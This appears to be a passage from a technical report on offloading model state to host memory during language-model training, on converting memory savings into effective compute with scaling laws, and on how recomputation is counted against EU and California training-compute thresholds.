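The GPU memory needed for weights therefore depends on the size of the largest layer, not the number of layers. When Yuan and colleagues increased a model from 28 to 180 layers (7.6 to 43 billion parameters), the allocated GPU memory stayed at 3.83 GB, though throughput fell from 284 to 227 trillion FLOP/s. Making the layers five times as wide raised the allocation to 53.6 GB, so a model with very wide layers could still be too large for the GPU.

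When the team turned off double buffering in one test, throughput fell 31 percent, from 266 to 183 trillion FLOP/s.

### When transfers cost no time

Double buffering hides a transfer only if the GPU has enough work to do while the next weights arrive. Suppose a layer has *w* weights of two bytes each, and the GPU processes *n* tokens every time it loads the layer. Let *F* be the number of operations per second that the GPU sustains when it never waits, and *B* the number of bytes per second that the link carries in one direction. In the forward pass,

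transfer time = 2*w* / *B*

computing time = 2*wn* / *F*

The transfer is hidden if computing takes at least as long, which means

*n* ≥ *F* / *B*.

The number of weights cancels out, so the condition is the same for large and small models as long as neighbouring layers are similar in size. Recomputation has the same condition because it repeats the forward pass. The backward pass needs twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and the link carries weights in and gradients out. If the link can run at full speed in both directions at once, half as many tokens are enough. If the two directions share the bandwidth, the minimum is again *F*/*B*.

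An H200 that sustained 250 trillion FLOP/s and received 26 GB/s over the older link in Yuan and colleagues' machine would need 250 × 10^12 / (26 × 10^9), or about 9,600 tokens per load. This combination is assumed, because the 250 trillion figure comes from their GH200, which has a much faster link. A GPU that sustained 400 trillion FLOP/s over the older link would need about 15,400.

| GPU and link | Operations per second | Link speed in one direction | Tokens needed |
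|---|---|---|---|
| H200, older link | 250 trillion (assumed) | 26 GB/s | 9,600 |
| H200, newer link | 250 trillion (assumed) | 64 GB/s | 3,900 |
| GH200 | 250 trillion | 450 GB/s | 560 |
| RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card | 35 trillion | 16 GB/s | 2,200 |

The 26 GB/s figure is an achievable rate, but the others are rated speeds, so the real token counts in those cases would be somewhat higher. For the newer link and the GH200, the speed used is half the two-way rating.

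With fewer tokens, the run still works, but the link limits its speed, and the GPU performs only about *n* × *B* operations per second. At 1,000 tokens over the older link, that is 26 trillion, roughly a tenth of what the GPU could do. Loading the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model over that link takes 5.4 seconds whether the GPU then processes 1,000 tokens or 9,600. MegaTrain loads them three times per step, so each step takes at least 16 seconds.

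An H200 has ample memory for a batch of 9,600 tokens. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the inputs to all the layers would take 12.6 GB. Recomputing one layer at a time would take another 2.7 GB for that layer's activations, and the two weight buffers would take 3.5 GB. The total, excluding workspace, is about 19 GB, far below the card's 141 GB. A developer can't increase the batch without limit, though, because a model learns less from each token when batches are very large.

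The CPU's weight updates also have to keep up with the GPU. With MegaTrain's number formats, Adam reads 12 bytes and writes 10 for every parameter, or about 1.5 terabytes in total for a 70-billion-parameter model. Moving that much data takes about 7.7 seconds at 200 GB/s, the host memory bandwidth that Yuan and colleagues list for an H200 server. The GPU needs about 21 seconds for a step with 9,600 tokens and full recomputation, so the CPU can finish in time if it updates some layers while the GPU is still working on others.

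### What MegaTrain has trained

On a GH200, MegaTrain ran at 284 trillion FLOP/s with a 7-billion-parameter model, 264 trillion with 14 billion parameters and just over 250 trillion with 32 billion. At 14 billion, it was 1.84 times as fast as ZeRO-3 Offload, so the older program, which combines stage 3 with offloading, ran at about 143 trillion FLOP/s.

The two largest models, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-72B and the 120-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model GPT-OSS-120B, needed the H200 with 1.5 terabytes of host memory. Yuan and colleagues write that utilization remained high but show the speeds only in a chart. Their accuracy results cover only the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, which they fine-tuned on about 276,500 mathematics problems with answers. The 120-billion-parameter result is therefore evidence that such a model fits and runs, but not that a full fine-tuning run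 gives a good model, and none of the tests involved pretraining.

Some of the reported memory figures are too low for the method described. At 12 bytes per parameter, the 43-billion-parameter model needs 516 GB of host memory, but the reported figure is 418 GB, and the machine had only 480 GB. Part of the difference may come from updating each layer as its gradients arrive, without ever storing all the gradients at once, which would reduce the need to about 430 GB. This can't explain the 104 GB reported for a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, because Adam's two 32-bit averages alone should take 112 GB. The byte count is therefore a better basis for planning a run than these measurements.

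The RTX 3090 test still suggests how far offloading can extend the size of model that a cheap card can train. With 24 GB of GPU memory, the card trained the 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens per second, or about 29 million tokens a day. Each batch had three texts of 8,192 tokens each, about 11 times as many tokens as needed to hide the transfer time behind computation. ZeRO-3 Offload ran out of memory on the same model even with one text at a time.

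Offloading helps less when the GPU isn't short of memory. In a test with only four layers at the narrowest width, PyTorch's sharding program, FSDP, reached 501 trillion FLOP/s with offloading, compared with MegaTrain's 406 trillion. MegaTrain became faster than the other programs only as the layers became wider.

### Horizon-LM and an outside test

Three of MegaTrain's four developers had described nearly the same design two months earlier in *Horizon-LM* (Yuan, Sun and Ye, 2026). That design also keeps the model state in host memory, streams layers through two buffers and runs Adam on the CPU. *Horizon-LM* reports the same speeds as *MegaTrain* on the GH200 and A100, so it isn't independent confirmation.

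Both papers also compare their system with Gemini, the offloading program in the ColossalAI library. On an A100 with a 14-billion-parameter model, the new system was 8.1 times as fast as Gemini, compared with the twelvefold gain over ZeRO-3 Offload. The gain over ZeRO-3 Offload was much smaller on the GH200, probably because its faster link reduces the delay from poorly scheduled transfers.

*Horizon-LM*'s condition for hiding transfers counts one delivery of the weights and one return of the gradients per step. The MegaTrain paper describes three deliveries of the weights, for the forward pass, recomputation and the backward pass. An estimate based on *Horizon-LM*'s count would overstate the speed of a run with small batches by up to a factor of three.

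A separate team tested MegaTrain on a different kind of job. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OOM*, describe a system for training mixture-of-experts models on one server with several GPUs. These models are harder to stream, because the link has to deliver every expert's weights while each token uses only a few experts. The condition becomes

*n* ≥ (*F* / *B*) × (total parameters / active parameters).

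The main test model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, has 35 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. With the H200 figures above, it would need about 112,000 tokens per load instead of 9,600.

Yang and colleagues measured OOM's speed relative to other offloading programs at several batch sizes. FSDP2 is the newer version of PyTorch's sharding program.

| Hardware and text length | Baseline | OOM's throughput relative to the baseline |
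|---|---|---|
| Four H100s, 4,096 tokens | FSDP2 | 1.29–2.14 times |
| | ZeRO-Offload | 1.45–3.16 times |
| | MegaTrain | 2.46–6.63 times |
| Four RTX 4090s, 1,024 tokens | FSDP2 | 2.16–7.77 times |
| | ZeRO-Offload | 1.91–4.50 times |

OOM was at most 2.14 times as fast as FSDP2 on the H100s but at least 2.46 times as fast as MegaTrain. MegaTrain must therefore have been slower than FSDP2 at every batch size in that test, the reverse of most results in its own paper. A competing team ran the test on four GPUs, while MegaTrain's developers designed it for one. Even so, the result suggests that MegaTrain's large speedups may not carry over to other models and servers.

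### How OOM uses spare GPU memory

Moving the model state to host memory may leave a lot of GPU memory free, which OOM uses to save time. In one test with 32 texts of 4,096 tokens, streaming all the experts took 8.48 seconds per step and used 11.4 GiB on each GPU. When OOM kept the expert weights and optimizer values of 23 of the 40 layers on the GPUs, a step took 5.02 seconds and used 64.8 GiB on each GPU. The GPUs could then update those experts, which reduced data transfers and the CPU's work.

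OOM also runs the experts in one of two ways, depending on batch size. With small batches, each GPU holds different experts, and the GPUs send tokens to one another. With large batches, every GPU receives all the experts of the current layer and processes its own tokens, because the time spent loading the experts is spread over more tokens. At a batch of 128 texts, the second way took 12.2 seconds per step, and the first took 18.7 seconds.

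When texts are very long, the software should save attention's output rather than recompute it, because the output grows much more slowly with length than the computation needed to produce it. At 512,000 tokens per text, saving the output in host memory cut the time per step from 260 to 200 seconds but used another 161 GiB there. OOM recovered nearly all of that memory by recomputing half of the layer inputs, which made the step only 2.8 percent longer. With these methods, four H100s could train the model on texts of a million tokens, while FSDP2, ZeRO-Offload and MegaTrain ran out of GPU memory at half that length.

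Moving the main calculations to the CPU works much less well than moving data. Yang and colleagues also tested a program that runs the experts on the CPU, and it took 168 seconds for a step that OOM finished in 5 seconds. This supports Ren and colleagues' decision to give the CPU only the weight update.

To check that OOM doesn't make the model worse, the team continued training the 35-billion-parameter model separately with OOM and with FSDP2, starting from the same weights and using the same data in the same order. Over about 16 million tokens, far fewer than in a pretraining run, the two models' losses on text outside the training data never differed by more than 0.11 percent.

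### Adding up the memory

Offloading makes the GPU's share of the memory smaller, but the total remains large. Yang and colleagues' biggest model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, has 122 billion parameters and ran on four H100s. At 4,096 tokens per text, the highest reported figures were 1,612 GiB of host memory and 65.4 GiB on a GPU:

| Where the data was | Memory |
|---|---|
| Host memory | 1,612 GiB |
| HBM, 4 × 65.4 GiB | 262 GiB |
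| **Total** | **1,874 GiB, or about 2,010 GB** |

The total is an upper estimate, because some GPUs may have peaked below 65.4 GiB or at a different time from host memory. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, model state would take 1,952 GB, so OOM used about as much memory overall as the standard count predicts. About 86 percent of the memory it used was outside the accelerators, so a measure based only on HBM would exclude it.

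The 32-bit master weights and Adam's averages account for 1,363 GiB of the total. FSDP2 and ZeRO-Offload also keep a full set of 32-bit gradients in host memory, which raises their minimum to about 1,820 GiB. The server had 2,016 GiB, but FSDP2, ZeRO-Offload and MegaTrain all ran out of memory before completing a step. OOM fits because it needs space for only a few layers' gradients at a time.

Step times for the same model show how loading weights and updating them on the CPU affects speed. Doubling the batch from 64 to 128 texts lengthened a step by only 14 percent, from 46.0 to 52.3 seconds, so the GPUs must have spent much of each step at the smaller size waiting for transfers or updates. Doubling the batch again, to 256, lengthened the step by 84 percent, to 96.3 seconds. Computation then took up most of the time, and the four GPUs together processed 10,900 tokens per second.

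Without host memory, holding 2,010 GB would take about 25 H100s with 80 GB each. The host memory that replaces most of them would cost roughly $40,000 at the September 2026 chip price. With it, the owner of four H100s can train a model that would otherwise need a much larger cluster, but still has only their computing speed.

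## Converting a memory saving into effective compute

The value of a memory saving depends on how much it improves the model that the hardware's owner can train. Researchers express this improvement as effective compute, the training compute that a reference method would need to reach the same performance.

### What effective compute measures

The formal definition builds on a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs. It predicts a model's loss *L* from its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

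*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little data. Researchers estimate *A*, *B*, *α*, *β* and *E* from the runs.

To measure progress in training methods, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, replaced *N* and *D* with effective values that grow over time:

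effective parameters = *N* × e^(*p* × (*Y* − *Y*₀))

effective data = *D* × e^(*q* × (*Y* − *Y*₀))

Here *Y* is the year of the model, *Y*₀ is a reference year, and *p* and *q* are the rates at which methods improve. Effective compute is about six times the product of the effective parameter count and the effective token count, just as ordinary training compute is about 6*ND*. If better methods made every parameter and every token 1.5 times as effective as in the reference year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would count as 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute.

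In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) define effective compute more generally, as the training compute needed to match a model's performance without the improvements in algorithms. They stress that it is relative. A figure such as "four times the effective compute of GPT-4" means little without a stated measure of performance, such as loss on a particular set of text. Partly for this reason, they advise regulators not to use effective compute yet.

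Memory doesn't appear in either definition. Suppose two developers train the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same tokens, and one uses software that needs 30 percent less memory. Both runs require the same number of operations and reach the same loss, so they have the same effective compute. Sharding, offloading and recomputation leave effective compute unchanged for the same reason.

A memory saving raises effective compute only if a shortage of memory was limiting the developer. The shortage may have made the run impossible, slowed it down, or forced the developer to choose a smaller model than the available computing time could support.

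### The four steps

These possibilities lead to four questions, which are easiest to answer in order:

1. Does the run fit in memory?
2. What share of the hardware's peak rate does it reach?
3. How long does it take?
4. Is the model smaller than the compute budget warrants?

The first question depends on peak memory use on the fullest accelerator. Software that saves 30 percent of all memory lets the same hardware hold at most 1 / 0.7, or 1.43, times as much. The gain is smaller if the saving covers only some of the memory. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, activations take 91 of 1,211 GB. Cutting them by 30 percent saves 27 GB, so the hardware could hold only about 1.02 times as much.

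The second question calls for model FLOPs utilization, because hardware utilization also counts recomputation. The speeds that Yuan and colleagues report for MegaTrain appear to leave recomputation out. On an RTX 3090, a model with 7.62 billion parameters processed 768 tokens per second, and 6 × 7.62 billion × 768 is 35.1 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the speed they give. Dividing their speeds for a 14-billion-parameter model by the rated peaks gives the utilization:

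| Accelerator | Program | Rated peak, trillion FLOP/s | Speed reached, trillion FLOP/s | Model FLOPs utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | ZeRO-3 Offload | 312 | 10 | 3% |
| A100 | MegaTrain | 312 | 122 | 39% |
| RTX A6000 | MegaTrain | 154.8 | 56.8 | 37% |
| RTX 3090 | MegaTrain | 142 | 30.2 | 21% |

Memory affects utilization partly through the batch size. In one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, MegaTrain kept a checkpoint after every layer instead of every few layers. This took more GPU memory, so the largest batch that fit fell from 96 texts to 64, and speed fell from 266 to 240 trillion FLOP/s. (Those figures come from their table. Their text gives 32 texts and 184 trillion for the same test.)

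The answer to the third question follows from the second:

training time = 6*ND* / (number of accelerators × peak rate × model FLOPs utilization)

Answering the fourth question requires a scaling law. For any compute budget, there is a best balance between model size and the amount of training data. If limited memory forces the developer to use a smaller model, the run can still use the whole budget by training on more tokens, but the result will be worse than it would have been at the best balance.

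All the techniques in the previous sections change the answer to the first question, and any of them can change the fourth by making room for a larger model. They differ in what they do to utilization and to the quality of the model:

| Technique | Effect on model FLOPs utilization | Effect on loss for the same model and data |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and better placement | Little, unless the saved memory allows a faster configuration | None |
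| Recomputation | Lowers it by up to a quarter, unless a larger batch makes up for this | None |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | Speeds up multiplication, so the peak rate changes too | May raise it |
| Compressed optimizer values | Little | May raise it |
| Sharding | Lowers it if the accelerators wait for one another's data | None |
| Offloading | Lowers it unless each load of weights serves enough tokens | None |

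### One accelerator

Suppose someone trains a 70-billion-parameter model on a single accelerator by keeping the model state in host memory, as MegaTrain does. At 12 bytes per parameter, the model state takes 840 GB, which fits in a server with 1.5 TB of memory. Assume the accelerator sustains 250 trillion FLOP/s, which is about what Yuan and colleagues measured on a GH200, though with a 32-billion-parameter model.

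| | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 100 million |
| Operations required | 5.9 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^19 |
| Time on one accelerator | about 75 years | about 1.9 days |

The memory saving makes both runs possible in principle, but only fine-tuning is practical. Faster software can't make pretraining practical on a single A100, which would still need about 60 years if it always ran at its rated peak. About 300 accelerators at the assumed speed would finish in three months.

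Utilization matters more for the fine-tuning run. With small batches and the older link described in the previous section, the GPU might reach only 26 trillion FLOP/s. The run would then take 19 days instead of two.

Pretraining on a single accelerator is usually limited by time before memory. In a year at 250 trillion FLOP/s, an accelerator performs about 7.9 × 10^21 operations. According to the scaling law used in the next example, the best model for that budget has about eight billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, its model state would take 128 GB, which is less than the 141 GB on an H200. Offloading would make room for a much larger model, but a year would be too short to train it on enough tokens, and it would end up worse than the smaller one.

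The fine-tuning run uses only one 14,000th as many operations as the pretraining run, but this ratio understates its value because fine-tuning starts from a model that someone else has already trained. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining, including fine-tuning, can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A memory saving can therefore give a small developer access to much more capable models while adding almost nothing to the training compute that developer can supply.

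### A large run with a memory limit

In the second example, a developer can use up to 10^25 FLOP but has to fit each complete copy of the model in 640 GB, the combined memory of a server with eight 80 GB accelerators. This limit might arise if the developer had many such servers but the links between them were too slow for sharding. Each server would then have to train its own copy and exchange updates only occasionally.

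640 GB of memory holds 40 billion parameters at 16 bytes each, or 80 billion at 8 bytes each. One way to reach 8 bytes is to store the weights, the gradients and both of Adam's averages in 16 bits each and keep no master copy of the weights. Both counts leave no room for activations or workspace, so the real limits would be slightly lower.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, provide a scaling law for this calculation:

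*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01 / *N*^0.3478 + 2085.43 / *D*^0.3658

With 40 billion parameters, the budget is enough to train on 10^25 / (6 × 4 × 10^10), or 41.7 trillion tokens. The formula then adds 0.099 to the loss for having too few parameters and 0.022 for having too little data. Their sum, 0.121, is the part of the loss that more compute could reduce.

Without the memory limit, the best choice would be 312 billion parameters and 5.3 trillion tokens. The reducible loss would be 0.0945. When a developer always chooses the best model size, this law implies that reducible loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.178. The limited run's reducible loss is 1.277 times the optimum, so its effective compute is

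10^25 × 1.277^(−1/0.178) ≈ 2.5 × 10^24.

The run would use 10^25 FLOP and produce a model that a developer without the limit could have trained for a quarter as much.

| | 16 bytes per parameter | 8 bytes per parameter | No memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 40 billion | 80 billion | 312 billion |
| Training tokens | 41.7 trillion | 20.8 trillion | 5.3 trillion |
| Loss from too few parameters | 0.099 | 0.078 | 0.048 |
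| Loss from too little data | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| Total loss | 1.938 | 1.923 | 1.912 |
| Effective compute | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 10^25 |

Halving the memory per parameter multiplies effective compute by 2.1 in this case. A 30 percent saving would raise the limit from 40 to 57 billion parameters and effective compute from 2.5 to 3.8 × 10^24, a factor of 1.5. A 30 percent saving therefore increases what fits in memory by at most a factor of 1.43, but the gain in effective compute can be somewhat larger or much smaller.

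The gain depends strongly on the budget, because a larger budget calls for a larger model:

| Compute budget (FLOP) | Best model size without a limit | Effective compute at 40 billion parameters | Effective compute at 80 billion parameters | Gain from halving the bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 29 billion | 10^23 (limit not reached) | 10^23 (limit not reached) | None |
| 10^24 | 96 billion | 7.7 × 10^23 | 9.9 × 10^23 | 1.3 times |
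| 10^25 | 312 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 5.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 times |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.9 times |

The last row is hypothetical, since a 40-billion-parameter model would need more than 400 trillion tokens to use up the budget.

These gains depend on the 8-byte format training equally well. The 40- and 80-billion-parameter models differ in loss by only about 0.8 percent, so if the 8-byte format raised the loss by that much, the whole gain would disappear. The best trillion-token tests of 4-bit training had gaps of 0.8 to 1.2 percent, though they used other data, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Under the scaling law, a loss 0.1 percent higher at the 10^25 optimum is equivalent to cutting compute by about 11 percent, and a loss 1 percent higher is equivalent to cutting it by about 64 percent.

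### Why sharding usually removes the limit

Most developers who can train with 10^25 FLOP aren't limited to 640 GB of memory. The best model for that much compute has about 5 terabytes of model state, which fits on 63 accelerators with 80 GB each. Finishing the run in a year at 250 trillion FLOP/s per accelerator would take almost 1,300 accelerators. If the model state were split evenly among them, each would hold about 4 GB.

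Memory becomes less of a constraint on model size as clusters grow. The optimal number of parameters rises roughly with the square root of the compute budget. A cluster with 100 times as many accelerators should therefore train a model about 10 times as large in the same time, so each accelerator would hold only a tenth as much model state. The formula doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which need more memory for the same number of operations, but even ten times the model state would take only about 40 GB per accelerator in the example.

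A developer with a large, well-connected cluster will therefore gain little effective compute from a lower limit on model state. Saving memory may still let the cluster recompute less or divide the work in a faster way, which changes the answer to the second question. But in the earlier STWeaver test, the alternatives were only 7 to 25 percent slower.

The limit could still apply to training spread over separate small clusters. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, mentions a cap on the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response to such training. Under such a cap, software that halves the bytes per parameter would let a permitted cluster hold a model twice as large.

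### Uncertainty in the scaling law

The second example depends on numbers that are hard to estimate precisely. Besiroglu and colleagues didn't have the original data for their scaling law, so they reconstructed 240 training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, reading each run's loss from the colour of its dot. The runs used models of up to about 16 billion parameters and datasets of up to about 500 billion tokens, so the example extrapolates to a model at least 2.5 times as large and to more than 80 times as much data.

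The Chinchilla paper published its own version of the law, but the fitting program stopped too early. That version implied that the best ratio was about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected law agrees with the 20 that the developers used to train Chinchilla itself. Under the original law, with its unrounded constants, the 40-billion-parameter run is worth 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2.5 × 10^24, and halving the bytes per parameter gives a gain of 1.5 instead of 2.1.

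Even a fitting program that works properly can leave a lot of uncertainty. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. They fitted a law in the usual way, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest training compute in each set, the laws' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

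Some of that disagreement came from imperfect fitting, because the usual method missed the best possible fit by 2 to 180 percent, depending on the data. But better fitting may not remove the disagreement. In an artificial example, two laws that were both within 1 percent of the best fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

The factor of 2.1 may be more reliable than the two effective-compute figures behind it, because errors in the law affect both figures and may partly cancel. Still, it's better to treat the factor as a rough estimate and repeat the calculation with several laws that fit the data. Training small models under the actual memory limit would give more direct evidence, though it would still require extrapolating to the full run.

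### How fast training methods improve

Better training methods also raise effective compute, usually without changing how much memory training needs. Barnett's 2026 paper cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Ho and colleagues' estimate is near the low end. They collected results for 231 language models published from 2012 to 2023 and fitted the formula with effective parameters and data. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. It therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.4.

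Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild the total from individual improvements. They trained small models with and without particular changes, extrapolated the results to larger budgets and added an estimate from other studies for mixture-of-experts models. This gave a factor of about 2.1 a year, or 3,360 in total from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues' rate implies a total of about 22,000. Data selection, better ways of splitting text into tokens, many small improvements or errors in the extrapolation could account for the difference.

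Estimates also differ because they count different things. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text and left out improvements made after pretraining. Their figure includes better training data because their method can't separate good data from good algorithms. An estimate based on what finished systems can do may also include fine-tuning and reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Counting such changes would raise the annual rate.

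The gains from separate improvements can't always be multiplied to get their combined gain. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements separately, the product of the gains was 21.7, but the same improvements used together gave a gain of only 7.9.

### How the gain depends on scale

Some improvements save a larger share of the compute in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language network. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss.

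Their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so their results for large runs are extrapolated far beyond the models they trained. They estimate that the methods they counted gave a combined gain of about 20 times for a run of 10^16 FLOP and 3,360 times at the compute budgets of 2023. A small developer therefore can't assume that an improvement measured by a large company will bring the same gain.

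The choice of reference method can determine whether efficiency appears to grow over time. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models. Their efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as the runs get larger. It doesn't grow compared with an ordinary transformer, because the mixture-of-experts design saves a constant factor of two.

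The gain from choosing the right model size also depends on scale. Before the Chinchilla paper, developers followed an earlier scaling law that led them to train overly large models on too little data. Ho and colleagues calculate that correcting this mistake reduces the compute needed for the largest models by a factor of two to four. In the second example above, the memory limit causes the opposite mistake, a model that is too small trained on too much data, which increases the compute needed by about a factor of four.

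### Whether these rates include memory savings

The annual rates from Ho and colleagues and from Gundlach and colleagues largely leave out techniques that only save memory. Ho and colleagues cite FlashAttention as an example of algorithmic progress, but their data consist of parameters, tokens, dates and test results. If a memory saving lets a developer train a larger model, their method counts the larger *N* as more physical compute. Gundlach and colleagues say that FlashAttention saves time and energy without changing the number of operations, and that splitting a model across many accelerators makes large runs more feasible. They conclude that counting operations captures only part of the progress.

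*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses a broader definition. Its catalogue of 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 includes ZeRO and FlashAttention. Barnett estimates the compute used to develop each innovation but leaves the size of the resulting gains to future work. Nine of the 36 took a negligible number of operations to develop. Several of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so a few training steps are enough to test them.

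A forecast may need to account for both kinds of progress because they are mostly separate, but it shouldn't simply multiply them. In the second example, halving the bytes per parameter gives a one-time gain of a factor of 2.1, about as much as eight months of progress at a factor of three a year. Without the memory limit, the same saving adds nothing. Better algorithms can also change the best model size for a given budget, so anyone forecasting several years ahead has to repeat the four steps with the new scaling law.

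## Checking thresholds on training runs and clusters

Laws that single out large AI models often use a threshold of training compute. Anyone checking a run against such a threshold needs to know which operations the law counts. Rules on clusters instead use the rate at which a group of chips can calculate.

### Thresholds on training runs

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates language, images or video normally counts as general-purpose.

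These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The guidelines show how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. In May 2026 the Commission's web page for the guidelines still listed only the July 2025 text.

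California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". According to a guide by the law firm Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes operations used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the model. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that most of the law's duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

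*Executive Order 14110* (2023) used the same number for a federal reporting duty, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. His order of June 2026 selects models by their cyber capabilities rather than their training compute (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The lowest thresholds come from a proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP.

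| Rule | Threshold, in operations | What follows | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 (guidelines) | Documentation and copyright duties | Applies |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | Applies |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Signed September 2025 |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government | Rescinded January 2025 |
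| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 and 10^24 | Monitoring, then prohibition | Proposal |

Most memory savings don't change a training run's FLOP count. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens requires 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP whether the model state is in HBM or host memory, and however well the software places its tensors. If a saving lets the developer train a larger model on the same data, the FLOP count rises in proportion to the model's size, so the threshold still works as intended.

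LoRA lowers the operation count because the software never calculates gradients for the frozen weights. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) count four operations per token for each frozen weight, instead of six, in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the Commission's research centre. Recomputation is the harder case because it adds operations without changing the model.

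### Whether recomputed operations count

Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 19 trillion tokens. This requires 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Full recomputation raises the number the chips execute by a third, to 1.07 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold.

For the EU threshold, the Commission's guidelines let developers exclude "recomputation of activations to save memory" from their count. The run therefore counts as 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model isn't presumed to pose systemic risk, although the Commission could still designate it on other grounds. The Commission also warns that the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

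The Frontier Model Forum's *Measuring Training Compute*, an issue brief from an association of large AI developers, has the same rule. It excludes repeated operations because they only replace stored data and don't make the model more capable. SB 53's definition doesn't mention recomputation. A run that required 8 × 10^25 operations and executed 1.07 × 10^26 with recomputation would be below California's threshold by the Forum's method, but a literal reading of "computing power" used in training could put it above.

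Few runs fall into this gap. With full recomputation, the rule matters only for runs that require between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 operations in the EU, or between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 in California. With selective recomputation, which adds about 2 percent to the operation count, the gap almost disappears.

Leaving out recomputation makes the count harder to check from outside. The guidelines let developers use either of two methods. One works from the model and the data, and for large dense transformers it comes down to 6*ND*. The other works from the hardware:

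training compute = number of chips × time in use × peak rate × utilization

Suppose the run in the example used 10,000 H100s, each with a peak rate of 989 trillion FLOP/s, for 25 days. The answer then depends on the utilization figure used in the formula.

| Method | Utilization | Result | Compared with 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6*ND* | Not needed | 8.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Hardware, with model FLOPs utilization | 37.5% | 8.0 × 10^24 | Below |
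| Hardware, with hardware FLOPs utilization | 50% | 1.07 × 10^25 | Above |
| Chip-days at the peak rate | 100% assumed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Above |

The last row is a rough method that the Frontier Model Forum accepts for a first assessment. It gives an upper limit, so a developer whose result is below the threshold can stop there. The guidelines use the term "GPU utilisation" but don't specify whether it includes recomputation. They exclude recomputation elsewhere, so model FLOPs utilization, which also excludes it, is the consistent choice.

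Erben and colleagues recommend against excluding particular techniques, because hardware records can't show which operations belonged to which technique. An inspector who knew only that the chips in the example executed 1.07 × 10^25 operations would need the developer's recomputation settings to find the legal total. One criterion in Erben and colleagues' test for doubtful cases is whether a computation creates inputs to the training process that depend on the model's current state. Recomputed activations meet this criterion, so a literal application of the test would count them.

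They also propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If the hardware estimate includes recomputation, the mean in the example is 9.2 × 10^24, still below 10^25. (An annex to the study names the harmonic mean instead, which gives 9.1 × 10^24.) But the study also describes the utilization in the hardware method as model FLOPs utilization, which excludes recomputation. With that definition, both estimates would be 8 × 10^24, and comparing them wouldn't reveal any recomputation.

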